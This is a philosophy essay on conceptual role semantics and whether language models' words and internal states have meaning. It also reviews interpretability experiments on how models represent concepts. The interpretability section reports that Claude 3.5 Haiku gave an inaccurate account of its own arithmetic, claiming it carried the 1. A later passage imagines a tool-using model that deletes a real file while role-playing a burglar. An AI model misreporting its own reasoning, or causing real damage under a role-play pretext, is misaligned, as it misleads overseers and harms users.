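2. It makes "it is raining" false, because that isn't a theorem. It makes "it is not raining" false for the same reason.
3. It makes "it is raining or it is not raining" true, because that is a theorem.

So a sentence with "or" is true while both of its parts are false, which the usual truth table doesn't allow. No other truth table would describe this "or" either. "It is raining or it is windy" also has two false parts, but the valuation makes it false because it is not a theorem.

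Peacocke's method worked for "and" because each basic step went from some sentences to another sentence. One of the usual rules for "or" instead goes from two inferences to a third. If R follows from P, and R also follows from Q, then R follows from "P or Q". Carnap's valuation doesn't break this rule, because anything that follows both from "it is raining" and from "it is not raining" is a theorem, and so is true on that valuation.

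A second deviant valuation makes every sentence true. It respects every inference, because no inference can lead from a truth to a falsehood when nothing is false. According to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), Carnap found that every deviant interpretation makes either both a sentence and its negation true or neither of them true. The existence of such interpretations is surprising because the rules of classical logic allow exactly the inferences that the usual truth tables make valid. A person could therefore draw all and only the correct logical inferences without this fixing what her "or" and "not" mean.

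The problem depends partly on the logic. *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) shows that only one interpretation of intuitionistic logic's connectives fits its rules, at least on several standard theories in which a sentence can be true in some possible situations and not in others.

### Does rejection close the gap?

People reject claims as well as accepting them. Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt proposed that the rules for logical words should cover both. If we write "+" in front of a sentence that someone accepts and "−" in front of one that she rejects, two of the rules for "not" are:

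- From − P, infer + not-P.
- From + not-P, infer − P.

Suppose it is correct to accept a sentence if it is true and to reject it if it is false. The valuation that makes only theorems true then breaks the first rule, which requires accepting a sentence's negation if it is correct to reject the sentence. This valuation makes "it is raining" false, so the rule requires accepting "it is not raining", but the valuation makes that false too. The valuation that makes every sentence true breaks the second rule, which requires rejecting a sentence if it is correct to accept its negation. This valuation makes "it is not raining" true, so the rule requires rejecting "it is raining", which is also true.

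Carnap's own remedy included a rule marking certain sentences as refuted, but this excluded only the interpretations that make a sentence and its negation both true. To exclude those that make neither true, he also allowed an inference to have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap’s Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, report that rules with rejection and rules with several conclusions each fix the usual truth tables.

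Both remedies can look circular, because rejecting a claim may just be accepting its negation, and saying that at least one of several conclusions is true uses "or". A role theorist can give a partial answer for rejection. In the system where Block's arrow means "if ... then", the presence of one sentence can block another, and we can describe this without using "not". Rejection of P might be a state that keeps P from being accepted, which differs from having no opinion. But the argument also requires that a rejection be correct when the sentence is false, and blocking doesn't guarantee this. The role theorist needs a further reason to accept that requirement, perhaps that people's actions usually succeed when they accept truths and reject falsehoods.

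Murzi and Topey prefer a solution that adds no new signs. They apply the rule for "or" to one valuation at a time. An inference from P to R counts as good on a valuation if P is false or R is true. Let R be "grass is green". Carnap's valuation makes "it is raining" and "it is not raining" false, so the inference from either one to R is good on it. The rule then requires the inference from "it is raining or it is not raining" to R to be good too. But the valuation makes that "or" sentence true and R false, because only the first is a theorem, so the rule excludes the valuation. To use this solution, a role theorist has to show that people apply the rule in this stricter way when they reason.

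Words like "everything" are harder. Carnap considered an interpretation on which "everything is F" is true only if everything is F and some particular object is also G. Murzi and Topey argue that a suitable form of the rules excludes this interpretation too, if people are committed to keeping the rules when they add new words to their language. If "everything" left something out, someone could later name it, and the step from "everything is F" to "this thing is F" could fail. Kripke's sceptic would ask what fact about a person commits her to keeping a rule in cases that have not come up.

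Carnap's argument supports several equally good interpretations of only some words, and only if a role consists of which sentences follow from which. "And", for example, keeps its usual truth table. Since people do more with sentences than infer some from others, his result threatens conceptual role semantics much less than Kripke's does.

### Brandom's commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom builds rejection and correctness into roles from the start. On his view, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. If a woman says the bridge is closed, she is committed to the claim that nobody can drive across it, whether or not she has thought of this. She may or may not be entitled to her commitment. Other people take her to be entitled to it unless someone gives a good reason against it, such as having just driven over the bridge. She can regain her entitlement by giving reasons of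 her own. Each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game.

Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, uses an idea of Greg Restall and David Ripley to explain implication. On this account, premises imply a conclusion if nobody could be entitled to accept all of them while rejecting the conclusion. This respects Harman's distinction between implication and reasoning, because it doesn't settle which part of that combination a person should give up.

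Brandom's theory addresses Kripke's complaint that dispositions can't explain what someone ought to say. A woman who means addition and answers "5" has undertaken a commitment to which she isn't entitled. But we can also ask the sceptic's question about her community. Some numbers are too long for any of its members to add, so their dispositions to criticize each other fit both addition and skaddition. Brandom can reply that commitments and entitlements are not just dispositions, but then his theory doesn't give the explanation of content in terms of causes and effects that Harman and Block hoped for.

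The solution Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein also appeals to a community, but it accepts that there is no fact about what a speaker means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds only that we may say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. Brandom requires more than agreement because he thinks a whole community can be wrong.

Chalmers suspects that theories like Brandom's have the explanation backwards, because what a person ought to infer from a claim seems to depend on what the claim means and so can't explain it. Brandom also compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2021), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is clearly a matter of what anyone ought to do.

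Putnam's permutation is a separate difficulty. In *Roles and Reasons* (2025), another of the same lectures, a claim's role includes how its implications would change if we added premises. For example, that a lion is hungry is a reason to expect it to chase a nearby gazelle, and it remains a reason if a beetle moves along a distant branch, but not if lightning has just struck the lion. Such roles include much more than the inferences someone has made, but they are still relations between whole claims, which don't change when we permute the references of words. Brandom even counts it as a virtue that sentences and the worldly states they describe can have the same role. That roles leave reference open is a problem for anyone who wants them to explain reference, but not for Brandom if, as Chalmers reads him, he rejects truth-conditional content altogether.

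### Chalmers's two tiers

Chalmers does want to explain reference and truth conditions. His proposal has three steps:

1. Start with a first tier of basic concepts. Candidates include concepts of colour, space, time and number.
2. For any other concept, collect the inferences connecting it with more basic concepts that are the right kind to fix its content. He calls these "C-inferences", where "C" could stand for "constitutive", "compelling" or "conceptual".
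3. Interpret the concept so that these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, whatever the world turns out to be like.

He also allows C-inferences that have exceptions, as with the concept of knowledge. If someone doesn't believe a claim, or the claim isn't true, she doesn't know it. If she has a justified true belief, we infer that she knows it unless we learn something that overrides this inference. Suppose she reads "three o'clock" from a stopped clock and it happens to be three. Her belief is justified and true, but it depends on the false assumption that the clock is working. A further inference, from "based on a falsehood" to "not knowledge", then overrides the earlier one. With a few inferences ranked like this, a person can classify many cases without a full definition of knowledge.

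This limits permutation. Suppose "is north of" has its usual reference because it is a basic concept. If "Oslo" then refers to Rome and "Cairo" refers to Oslo, "Oslo is north of Cairo" means that Rome is north of Oslo, which is false. In the three-city example, fixing that relation is enough to fix both names, since only Oslo has no city to its north and only Cairo has no city to its south.

For Kripke's sceptic, Chalmers points out that we can define addition using the concept of a number's successor, which is the next number after it:

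x + 0 = x

x + (the successor of y) = the successor of (x + y)

Quus breaks the second rule. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the rule requires 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. If "successor" has its usual meaning, a person who follows these rules for all numbers means addition, even though she will only ever add a few of them.

But then the sceptic will ask about "successor", just as he rejected the appeal to marbles by reinterpreting "count". Chalmers suggests two ways such a basic concept could get its content. It might come from direct acquaintance with what the concept is about. Chalmers is willing to leave this acquaintance unexplained, but Kripke would probably find it as mysterious as a basic fact that someone means addition. Or the content might come from a distinctive pattern of inference, though Chalmers admits that this would face some of the standard problems for theories based on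 inference.

He is more worried about how to pick out the C-inferences. If they are the ones a person can justify without evidence from experience, then which inferences count probably depends on what her concepts mean, which would make the theory circular. He considers psychological signs instead, such as whether she finds an inference compelling without further argument or would never give it up, but grants that each is imperfect. He is "far from entirely confident" that the project can succeed. Even if it does, more than one interpretation may sometimes make all of a person's C-inferences correct, and he accepts that her concept is then indeterminate between them.

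## The dispute over whether language models mean anything

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers. As Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), each layer adjusts a token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" has one vector after "river" and another after "savings". The numbers at each stage, called *activations*, are the model's internal states. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, engineers compare its predictions with real text and adjust the model to reduce its errors. Most chatbots then go through *fine-tuning*,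 in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

The question of whether a language model means anything can be about the text it produces, its activations, or the character that seems to be speaking. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play Sherlock Holmes, and it writes "I live in Baker Street". The sentence means something to anyone who reads English, and the character has told us where he lives. It doesn't follow that any activation represents where the speaker lives, though some may represent where Holmes lives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues to understand chatbot dialogue in general as role-play. Conceptual role semantics is mainly about the activations, because it is a theory of inner states. In Block's terms, the text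 could inherit a meaning from its readers even if the activations had no meaning of their own.

### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering them itself. It can keep up small talk, but when someone asks how to build a coconut catapult, it fails because it can't connect the words with coconuts. Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, and the octopus has access only to the expressions.

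Their prediction about the catapult has not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions sensibly, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the change. But Bender and Koller's original story was persuasive partly because the octopus's ignorance showed in what it wrote. If nothing it writes could reveal its ignorance, we have only the intuition that the signals mean nothing to it, which is the same kind of intuition Searle relied on in the Chinese room.

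### A reply from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume that meaning depends on reference and don't argue for it. Their own argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Reference does not determine meaning. "Justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" mean something, though there is nothing to point to.
2. A concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered.
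3. So what a system means depends on how its internal states relate to each other.
4. We can't tell how they relate from the system's architecture, its training data or its training objective. We have to examine the states.
5. People's concepts shaped the text that people wrote, so a system that learns to predict the text could acquire similar conceptual roles.
6. Language models succeed at many tasks that require relating concepts correctly, and the arrangement of their vectors partly matches human judgments of similarity.
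7. So language models probably have some of the same kind of meaning that people have.

Step 4 is a good answer to the claim that a model can't mean anything because it only predicts the next word. The training objective specifies what engineers reward, but systems organized in very different ways might earn that reward. Piantadosi and Hill mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it is trained without zinc ions, it often leaves a space where one belongs, with parts of the protein arranged correctly around it. So a network can learn structure that isn't explicit in its data, though this doesn't show that any of its states are about zinc.

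The argument for step 1 is weaker. Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and ants that use pheromones as stamps. They conclude that reference can't determine the concept, because nobody who knows the word has considered all of these cases. This is an objection to the idea that knowing a word means knowing a list of the things it applies to, but not to a causal theory, which allows a word to refer to things its users have never thought about.

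Step 3 also conflicts with another of Piantadosi and Hill's claims, that reference is an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. If a role can include a relation to something outside the system, as Harman believed, we can't discover the whole role by examining internal states. Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each trained a model on texts from before anyone knew any chemistry. The texts could match word for word, and so could the models' activations. But the writers on Earth were writing about H2O, and those on Twin Earth about XYZ. If that affects what the models' states refer to, then the origin of the training data matters after all.

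### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that text has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In their main example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that her statement is false. If so, she was talking about an animal, even though her listeners took her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention settled what she said. The intention needn't be explicit, because Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that the first one led her to speak.

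They give several reasons why models lack even this kind of intention. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, and a model represents "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the last point is true only of the vector a token starts with. Later layers replace it with one that depends on the surrounding text, so a model could have one state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and either could lead it to write "bat". This is close to what they require of Sita. They could reply that neither state is about bats, but then they need a theory of what gives inner states their content, and whether models have intentions will depend on that theory.

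Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss the word that suits conceptual role semantics best. Piantadosi and Hill had said that a symbol means "and" if it interacts in the right way with symbols for truth and falsehood, and that a network could learn to build such symbols out of other materials. A standard construction from mathematical logic shows how this is possible:

TRUE(x, y) = x

FALSE(x, y) = y

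AND(p, q) = p(q, FALSE)

TRUE is a rule that takes two things and returns the first, and FALSE returns the second. So AND(TRUE, q) is q and AND(FALSE, q) is FALSE, as conjunction requires, even though none of the ingredients is a logical symbol to begin with.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that a role of this kind gives "and" its meaning for people, and that a model's inputs and outputs follow the usual rules. They still think the model's "and" means nothing. An AND gate, an electronic component, outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1s. We can read a 1 as "true", but it could equally stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. So a system can have the structure of conjunction without meaning "and". The rules give "and" a meaning only if the items it joins express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have shown that a model's outputs don't.

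They could have made this example stronger. If we read 0 as "true" and 1 as "false", the same gate gives "false" only when both inputs are false, which is the truth table for "or". Neither reading fits the gate better than the other. But a role theorist can explain that the gate has nothing like acceptance. In Harman's account, "and" joins thoughts that a person can accept, and accepting a thought affects what she goes on to infer and do in a way that merely considering it does not. The comparison with the gate doesn't settle whether a language model has something like acceptance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that question by appealing to the model's lack of intentions, so their argument about "and" is no stronger than their argument about bats. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if a model has learned the right relations for logical words, its representations of them may be as meaningful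 as such representations can be.

### Whether a model can believe anything

To accept a claim is, roughly, to believe it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that has learned only from ordinary text has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. A false belief is defective. A man who wrongly believes that he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but he would make none by just imagining it. The states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, so they can misrepresent the world without being defective. If most of the training text came from people who thought that the sun goes round the earth, states that represented the sun as moving would do that job perfectly.

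Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument only to models that have had no further training. They think that fine-tuning for truthful answers, adding a camera, or training on texts selected because they were true could make truth part of what a model's states are for. The chatbots most people use have been fine-tuned, so the argument doesn't show that they lack beliefs. However, Hofweber and colleagues raise the worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always what is true.

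The argument is about belief and grants that the states have content. It still matters to a role theorist, because Harman and Block describe roles largely in terms of what a thinker accepts. The man can imagine being a chef because he has concepts, such as that of a restaurant, that he also uses in his beliefs. If a system could only imagine things, its concepts would lack a large part of their usual role.

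Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim, P. We ask "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and of all those that disagree:

strength of belief in P = (probability of agreeing) / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to avoiding the question, the strength of its belief is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. With such scores we could try applying Field's definition of conceptual role to a model, by adding different suppositions to the question and checking whether two sentences always get the same score. But the measure depends on sincere answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say it won't work for models that can lie. Role-play causes a similar problem. If we tell a chatbot to answer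 as a medieval monk and ask whether the earth goes round the sun, the score will reflect the monk's beliefs rather than the chatbot's.

### An unfamiliar kind of processing

In a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, Freire and colleagues doubt that conceptual role semantics applies to language models at all. They say the patterns behind a model's outputs don't resemble the processing the theory describes, and that such processing involves non-linguistic representations of the outside world, which models lack.

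The first objection depends on how much resemblance the theory requires. Block described the role of his inner arrow in terms of how some sentences tend to produce or prevent others, and layers of vectors could have such tendencies without containing anything like a sentence. But he also assumed that thoughts have parts that can be recombined. If nothing in a model's activations behaves like a reusable part, his version of the theory doesn't fit, although another functional theory might. Researchers can investigate by experiment whether activations have such parts.

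The second objection is more serious for a model trained only on text, because Harman and Block both count perception as part of a conceptual role. Even so, "lack" may be too strong, since the same review describes evidence that models trained only on text develop internal states that track features of the world, such as where places are. Freire and colleagues reply that a researcher may be able to read information off a state that the model doesn't use. They are right to distinguish information a researcher can read from information the model uses, and a role theorist should agree, because on that theory a state has its content because of what it does in the system.

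### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the views in this debate by whether they credit models with *inferential* semantics, which concerns how pieces of text are related, and *referential* semantics, which concerns how words are related to things. He finds five positions in the literature:

1. Models have neither kind. Searle, Bender and Koller hold this view.
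2. Models have only the inferential kind. Søgaard puts Rapaport here, along with Piantadosi and Hill.
3. Models have both kinds, and their words refer because their internal states have a structure similar to the world's. Søgaard has defended this view himself.
4. Models have both kinds, and their words refer because training connects them to a chain of human speakers and writers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, two philosophers of language, hold a view like this.
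5. Models have the inferential kind, but only chatbots that have learned from human feedback have the referential kind too. Patrick Butlin, another philosopher, has argued for this, and Søgaard also places Coelho Mollo and Millière here.

Søgaard doubts that the first two positions differ much. A model is too small to memorize all its training text, so it has to predict missing words by working out how things are related, and it may not matter whether we call the result "syntax" or "semantics". Havlík (2023) goes further in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, arguing that even rule-following computers have "minimal semantic contents", because they have to identify a symbol as a symbol before they can apply a rule to it. This seems wrong, since a vending machine has to tell coins apart before it can give change, but it can do so by size and weight without representing them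 as money.

Søgaard supports the third position by noting that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models without telling them which words are translations of which, by finding the best match between the arrangements of the two languages' vectors. But this only connects representations with other representations, as Søgaard admits when he calls the result "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world. A match in structure also doesn't explain why matching should amount to reference. Søgaard answers that models use the arrangement of their vectors to draw inferences, and that they perform better when the arrangement matches more closely. If so, the match helps explain their success, which is a better reason to care about it than the match alone.

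Søgaard objects that the fourth position makes reference too easy. Suppose two models trained on the same text both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". The first does so because it links slamming with doors, and the second because it links Benny with doors. If only the chain of writers matters, we have no reason to say that the first model understands "door" any better than the second. Block could say that the word has the same reference in both models but a different role, so the example supports a two-factor theory at least as well as it supports Søgaard's own conclusion. Søgaard favours a sixth position, which combines the third and fourth. He thinks that internal structure is the natural explanation for colour words, and a chain of speakers for names.

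Against the fifth position, Søgaard imagines a model already so good at conversation that fine-tuning changes nothing in it. The resulting chatbot has exactly the same parameters as the original, yet on the fifth position only the chatbot's words refer to anything. If people copied both files, there would be many identical models, only some of which understood language. Søgaard finds this absurd, but someone who accepts Putnam's argument already believes that two internally identical speakers can refer to different things because of their histories. The example does show that a model's history would have to make a difference even when it had left no trace in the model.

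### From a dictionary to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for reference starts from an example by Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more entries, never to anything in the world. A language model seems to have the same problem, with vectors in place of words.

They argue that a representation can refer to something only if two conditions hold. It must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, and a history of learning or selection must have given it a function that concerns the world, so that it can be wrong. They think models can meet the first condition indirectly, as most people do with enriched uranium. Few of us have come across any, but what others have said and written connects our thoughts to it. For the second condition they appeal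 mainly to fine-tuning. When raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails at this if it gets the facts wrong.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly small part of making a model, and that models could already write impressively without it. He thinks it would be odd if this step made the difference between having meaning and having none. This objection isn't decisive, because a small change can matter a great deal, as a signature does to a contract. A harder problem is that raters judge whole answers. If we permute what the words refer to, as in Putnam's argument, every true answer stays true and earns the same reward. So fine-tuning for truth can't explain why the model's word "Oslo" refers to Oslo, and the explanation has to come from the first condition, the chain of causes.

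### Starting from words

Grindrod suggests that philosophers have been applying the wrong theories. Coelho Mollo and Millière use theories of how mental states get their content, but most people want to know whether a model's sentences mean anything. Grindrod thinks we should look to theories of language to answer that question.

The English philosopher Gareth Evans held that a community keeps a body of information about each thing it names. *Producers* can add to this information because they can meet the thing and recognize it. *Consumers* can only draw on what others have passed down. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. He also applies Millikan's theory, on which people keep repeating words because of what the words do for speakers and hearers.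 If an ant happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, the trail means nothing, because the history of those words played no part in making the trail. A language model, by contrast, writes words because of how people have used them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think borrowing a name still takes an intention. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If most uses of "Muhammad" in its training text referred to a famous boxer, the proposal implies that the chatbot is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory on which training alone determines what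 a name refers to. But the customer's details are in the conversation. If they shape the activations that produce the name, and inner states also help determine what it refers to, there is reason to think the chatbot is talking about the customer.

Grindrod's proposal could be right about a model's sentences even if the model's activations mean nothing. But the proposal may also help explain how activations could have meaning. In Harman's discussion of oaks, a novice's concept gets its content from a word he picked up from people who know about trees. If a model's word "oak" refers to oaks, an internal state with the right connections to that word might be about oaks too.

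### Who is keeping score

Two recent papers apply Brandom's theory of commitments and entitlements to language models and reach very different conclusions. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think the theory suits language models well. Brandom does not start his account of meaning from what words represent or what speakers intend, so we can apply it to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions. They add that truth, for a model, is a kind of consensus, which human feedback helps to establish.

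Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to argue that only the human in a conversation with a language model has commitments. The human judges whether the model's text is correct, decides what to do with it and answers for the results. On this view, a speaker can undertake a commitment only if she belongs to a practice in which others can challenge her, penalize her and stop trusting her word. Because commitment depends on a speaker's position in a practice, Fenoglio says, no evidence about a model's abilities could show that it has commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

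Fenoglio seems closer to Brandom, who doesn't separate implications between sentences from the practice of holding people to what they say. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, customers will hold the shop, not the chatbot, to the promise. This is a reason to deny that the model means anything, but only if Brandom's theory is correct. Harman and Block explain roles by causes and effects, so on their theories a model could have meaningful internal states even if nobody held it responsible for anything.

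### What the theories imply about images and tools

Many current models take in images as well as text, and they can act by running programs, editing files or using websites. The three versions of conceptual role semantics have different implications for these models and for models that handle only text:

| Theory | Model with only text | Model with images and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short-arm role | could share "and" and "seven" with us, but hardly "red" | could share many more concepts with us |
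| Long-arm role | refers to things only through the people who write and read its text | also has its own connections to some things |
| Two-factor | has inner roles, plus whatever reference it borrows from writers | has richer inner roles and new routes to reference |

On a short-arm theory, a text-only model's concepts have roles that begin and end with tokens. This matters little for "seven", which people use largely in reasoning, but more for "red", which they apply mainly by looking. A text-only model could still have much of the role that "red" has for someone blind from birth, who knows that blood is red and that red is more like orange than like green. If the model can take in images, a picture of a tomato can also lead to "red", and the role comes closer to a sighted person's. But a short-arm theory gives no basis for saying that the model's state is about red things in the world.

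A long-arm theory can, but it has to say which outside things belong to a text-only model's role. The role runs from things in the world, through people who write about them, to the model, and then back through people who act on what it writes. If someone asks how to get to Oslo and catches the train the model recommends, the model's states have helped guide a journey to Oslo. Harman might count this as the model's normal context. But its states are connected much more closely with the *word* "Oslo", and we could interpret them as being about that word and what tends to follow it. This resembles the problem of why HORSE doesn't mean a pattern of light on the retina.

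Images help with this problem. If a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" both lead to the same internal state, the state doesn't correspond to either signal alone, and horses are the obvious thing the two signals have in common. Tools can help even more. A model that edits a file, runs it, reads the error message and edits it again is perceiving, reasoning about and changing the same thing. Its connection to the file doesn't depend on anyone else having written about it. So long-arm content in current models may be clearest when it is about files and web pages, and less clear when it is about horses.

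Coelho Mollo and Millière put less weight on images and bodies. They consider CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, and argue that nothing in its training gave it the function of representing the world accurately. They make a similar argument about SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded, so they think the robot's success can't give the model's states any meaning. They do accept that an agent in a virtual room refers to the objects in it. That agent learned a new name by looking at an object while it received the text "This is a dax", and then earned rewards for picking up a dax when told to. By this standard, tools would matter most when training rewards a model for what it achieves with them, as when engineers reward it for writing programs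 that pass tests.

They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Harman could agree with much of this and still think that images matter, because on his theory the link with perceiving red things helps make a concept the concept of *red*. A text-only model might refer to red things, as a blind person can, but have a different concept of them.

The two-factor theory separates these issues. Images and tools enrich the inner role, and they may also create new causal connections that reference requires. The theory also has a good reply to another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. They imagine a language with the same grammar and patterns of words as English but a completely different interpretation. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't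 sensitive to meaning. Block would say that this is another Twin Earth case. The two models share their inner roles but could still refer to different things, because their training texts are about different things.

Tools also make it harder to dismiss what a model does as role-play. A chatbot playing a burglar only writes about opening a safe, but a model with access to someone's computer can play a burglar and write a command that deletes a real file. On Harman's theory, that effect on the file helps give content to the internal states that led to the command.

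## What experiments on language models show about inner roles

Piantadosi and Hill argued that nobody can tell what a model's states mean without examining them. Language models are much easier to examine than brains because researchers can record every activation, change any of them, and run the model again on exactly the same text.

Suppose researchers think that a certain state is a model's concept of Texas. If content depends on conceptual role, they need three kinds of evidence. First, the right inputs, such as a sentence about Dallas, should cause the state. Second, changing the state should change the right inferences, so that replacing it with the model's state for California makes the model name Sacramento as the capital instead of Austin. Third, the pattern should hold across many contexts, because a state that helped with only one question about Texas might just link two phrases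 that often occur together. On Harman's theory, the state also needs the right relation to Texas itself.

### Reading a state and changing it

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information off activations. To look for a representation of cats, they show a network many pictures, record its activations, and train the probe to pick out the ones that came from pictures of cats. If the probe also works on new pictures, the activations carry information about cats. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could identify from its activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones.

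A successful probe shows a correlation, but not that the network uses the information. A doctor may tell from the stains on a man's fingers that he smokes, though the stains play no part in his decision to light a cigarette. To find out whether a state has a role, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. In one experiment on the Othello network, researchers altered the activations that indicated a black tile on a certain square to indicate a white one. The network then chose moves that fit a board with a white tile there.

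A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes did well on sentences without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would give. If the probes had found a state that marks a sentence as true, adding "not" should have reversed it. They had apparently found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

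### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known interventions on a commercial language model come from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they built a "replacement model" that approximates the original using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how features affect each other.

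Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The answer could have come from a similar memorized sentence or from an intermediate step that identified the state as Texas. In the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the Texas features operated at the same time.

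Since the replacement model is only an imitation, the researchers tested these steps in the original:

1. They suppressed the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals.
2. They suppressed the features for saying a capital. The model then completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
3. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" to find the model's features for California.
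4. They returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the Texas features have a role like that of Block's inner arrow, since they lead to "Austin" only in combination with the features for capitals. It also suggests that activations have the reusable parts Block's theory requires, though nothing in them looks like a sentence.

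Other experiments in the study tested whether features keep their roles in new contexts. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Fodor and Lepore had insisted that a word must contribute the same thing to every sentence it appears in, and this feature seems to contribute the same thing when the model does a sum and when it completes a bibliography.

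The model's method of adding also bears on Kripke's sceptic. One reply to him was that a person who adds column by column has no extra part for treating very long numbers differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method. For 36 + 59, some features give a rough sum near 92, others use a memorized table to find that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had carried the 1, so we can't rely on its own account to find out which function it computes. It also isn't obvious that this method extends to numbers of any length, as the column method does.

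Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because they worked. By their estimate, the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. Some interventions also needed unnaturally strong activations. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms in three languages, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength. A state's effects at that strength may be poor evidence of its role in ordinary thinking.

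### One replacement, many questions

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used a different method to run more systematic tests on newer models, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which activation pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, averaging over a thousand texts. They could then replace one word's pattern with another's.

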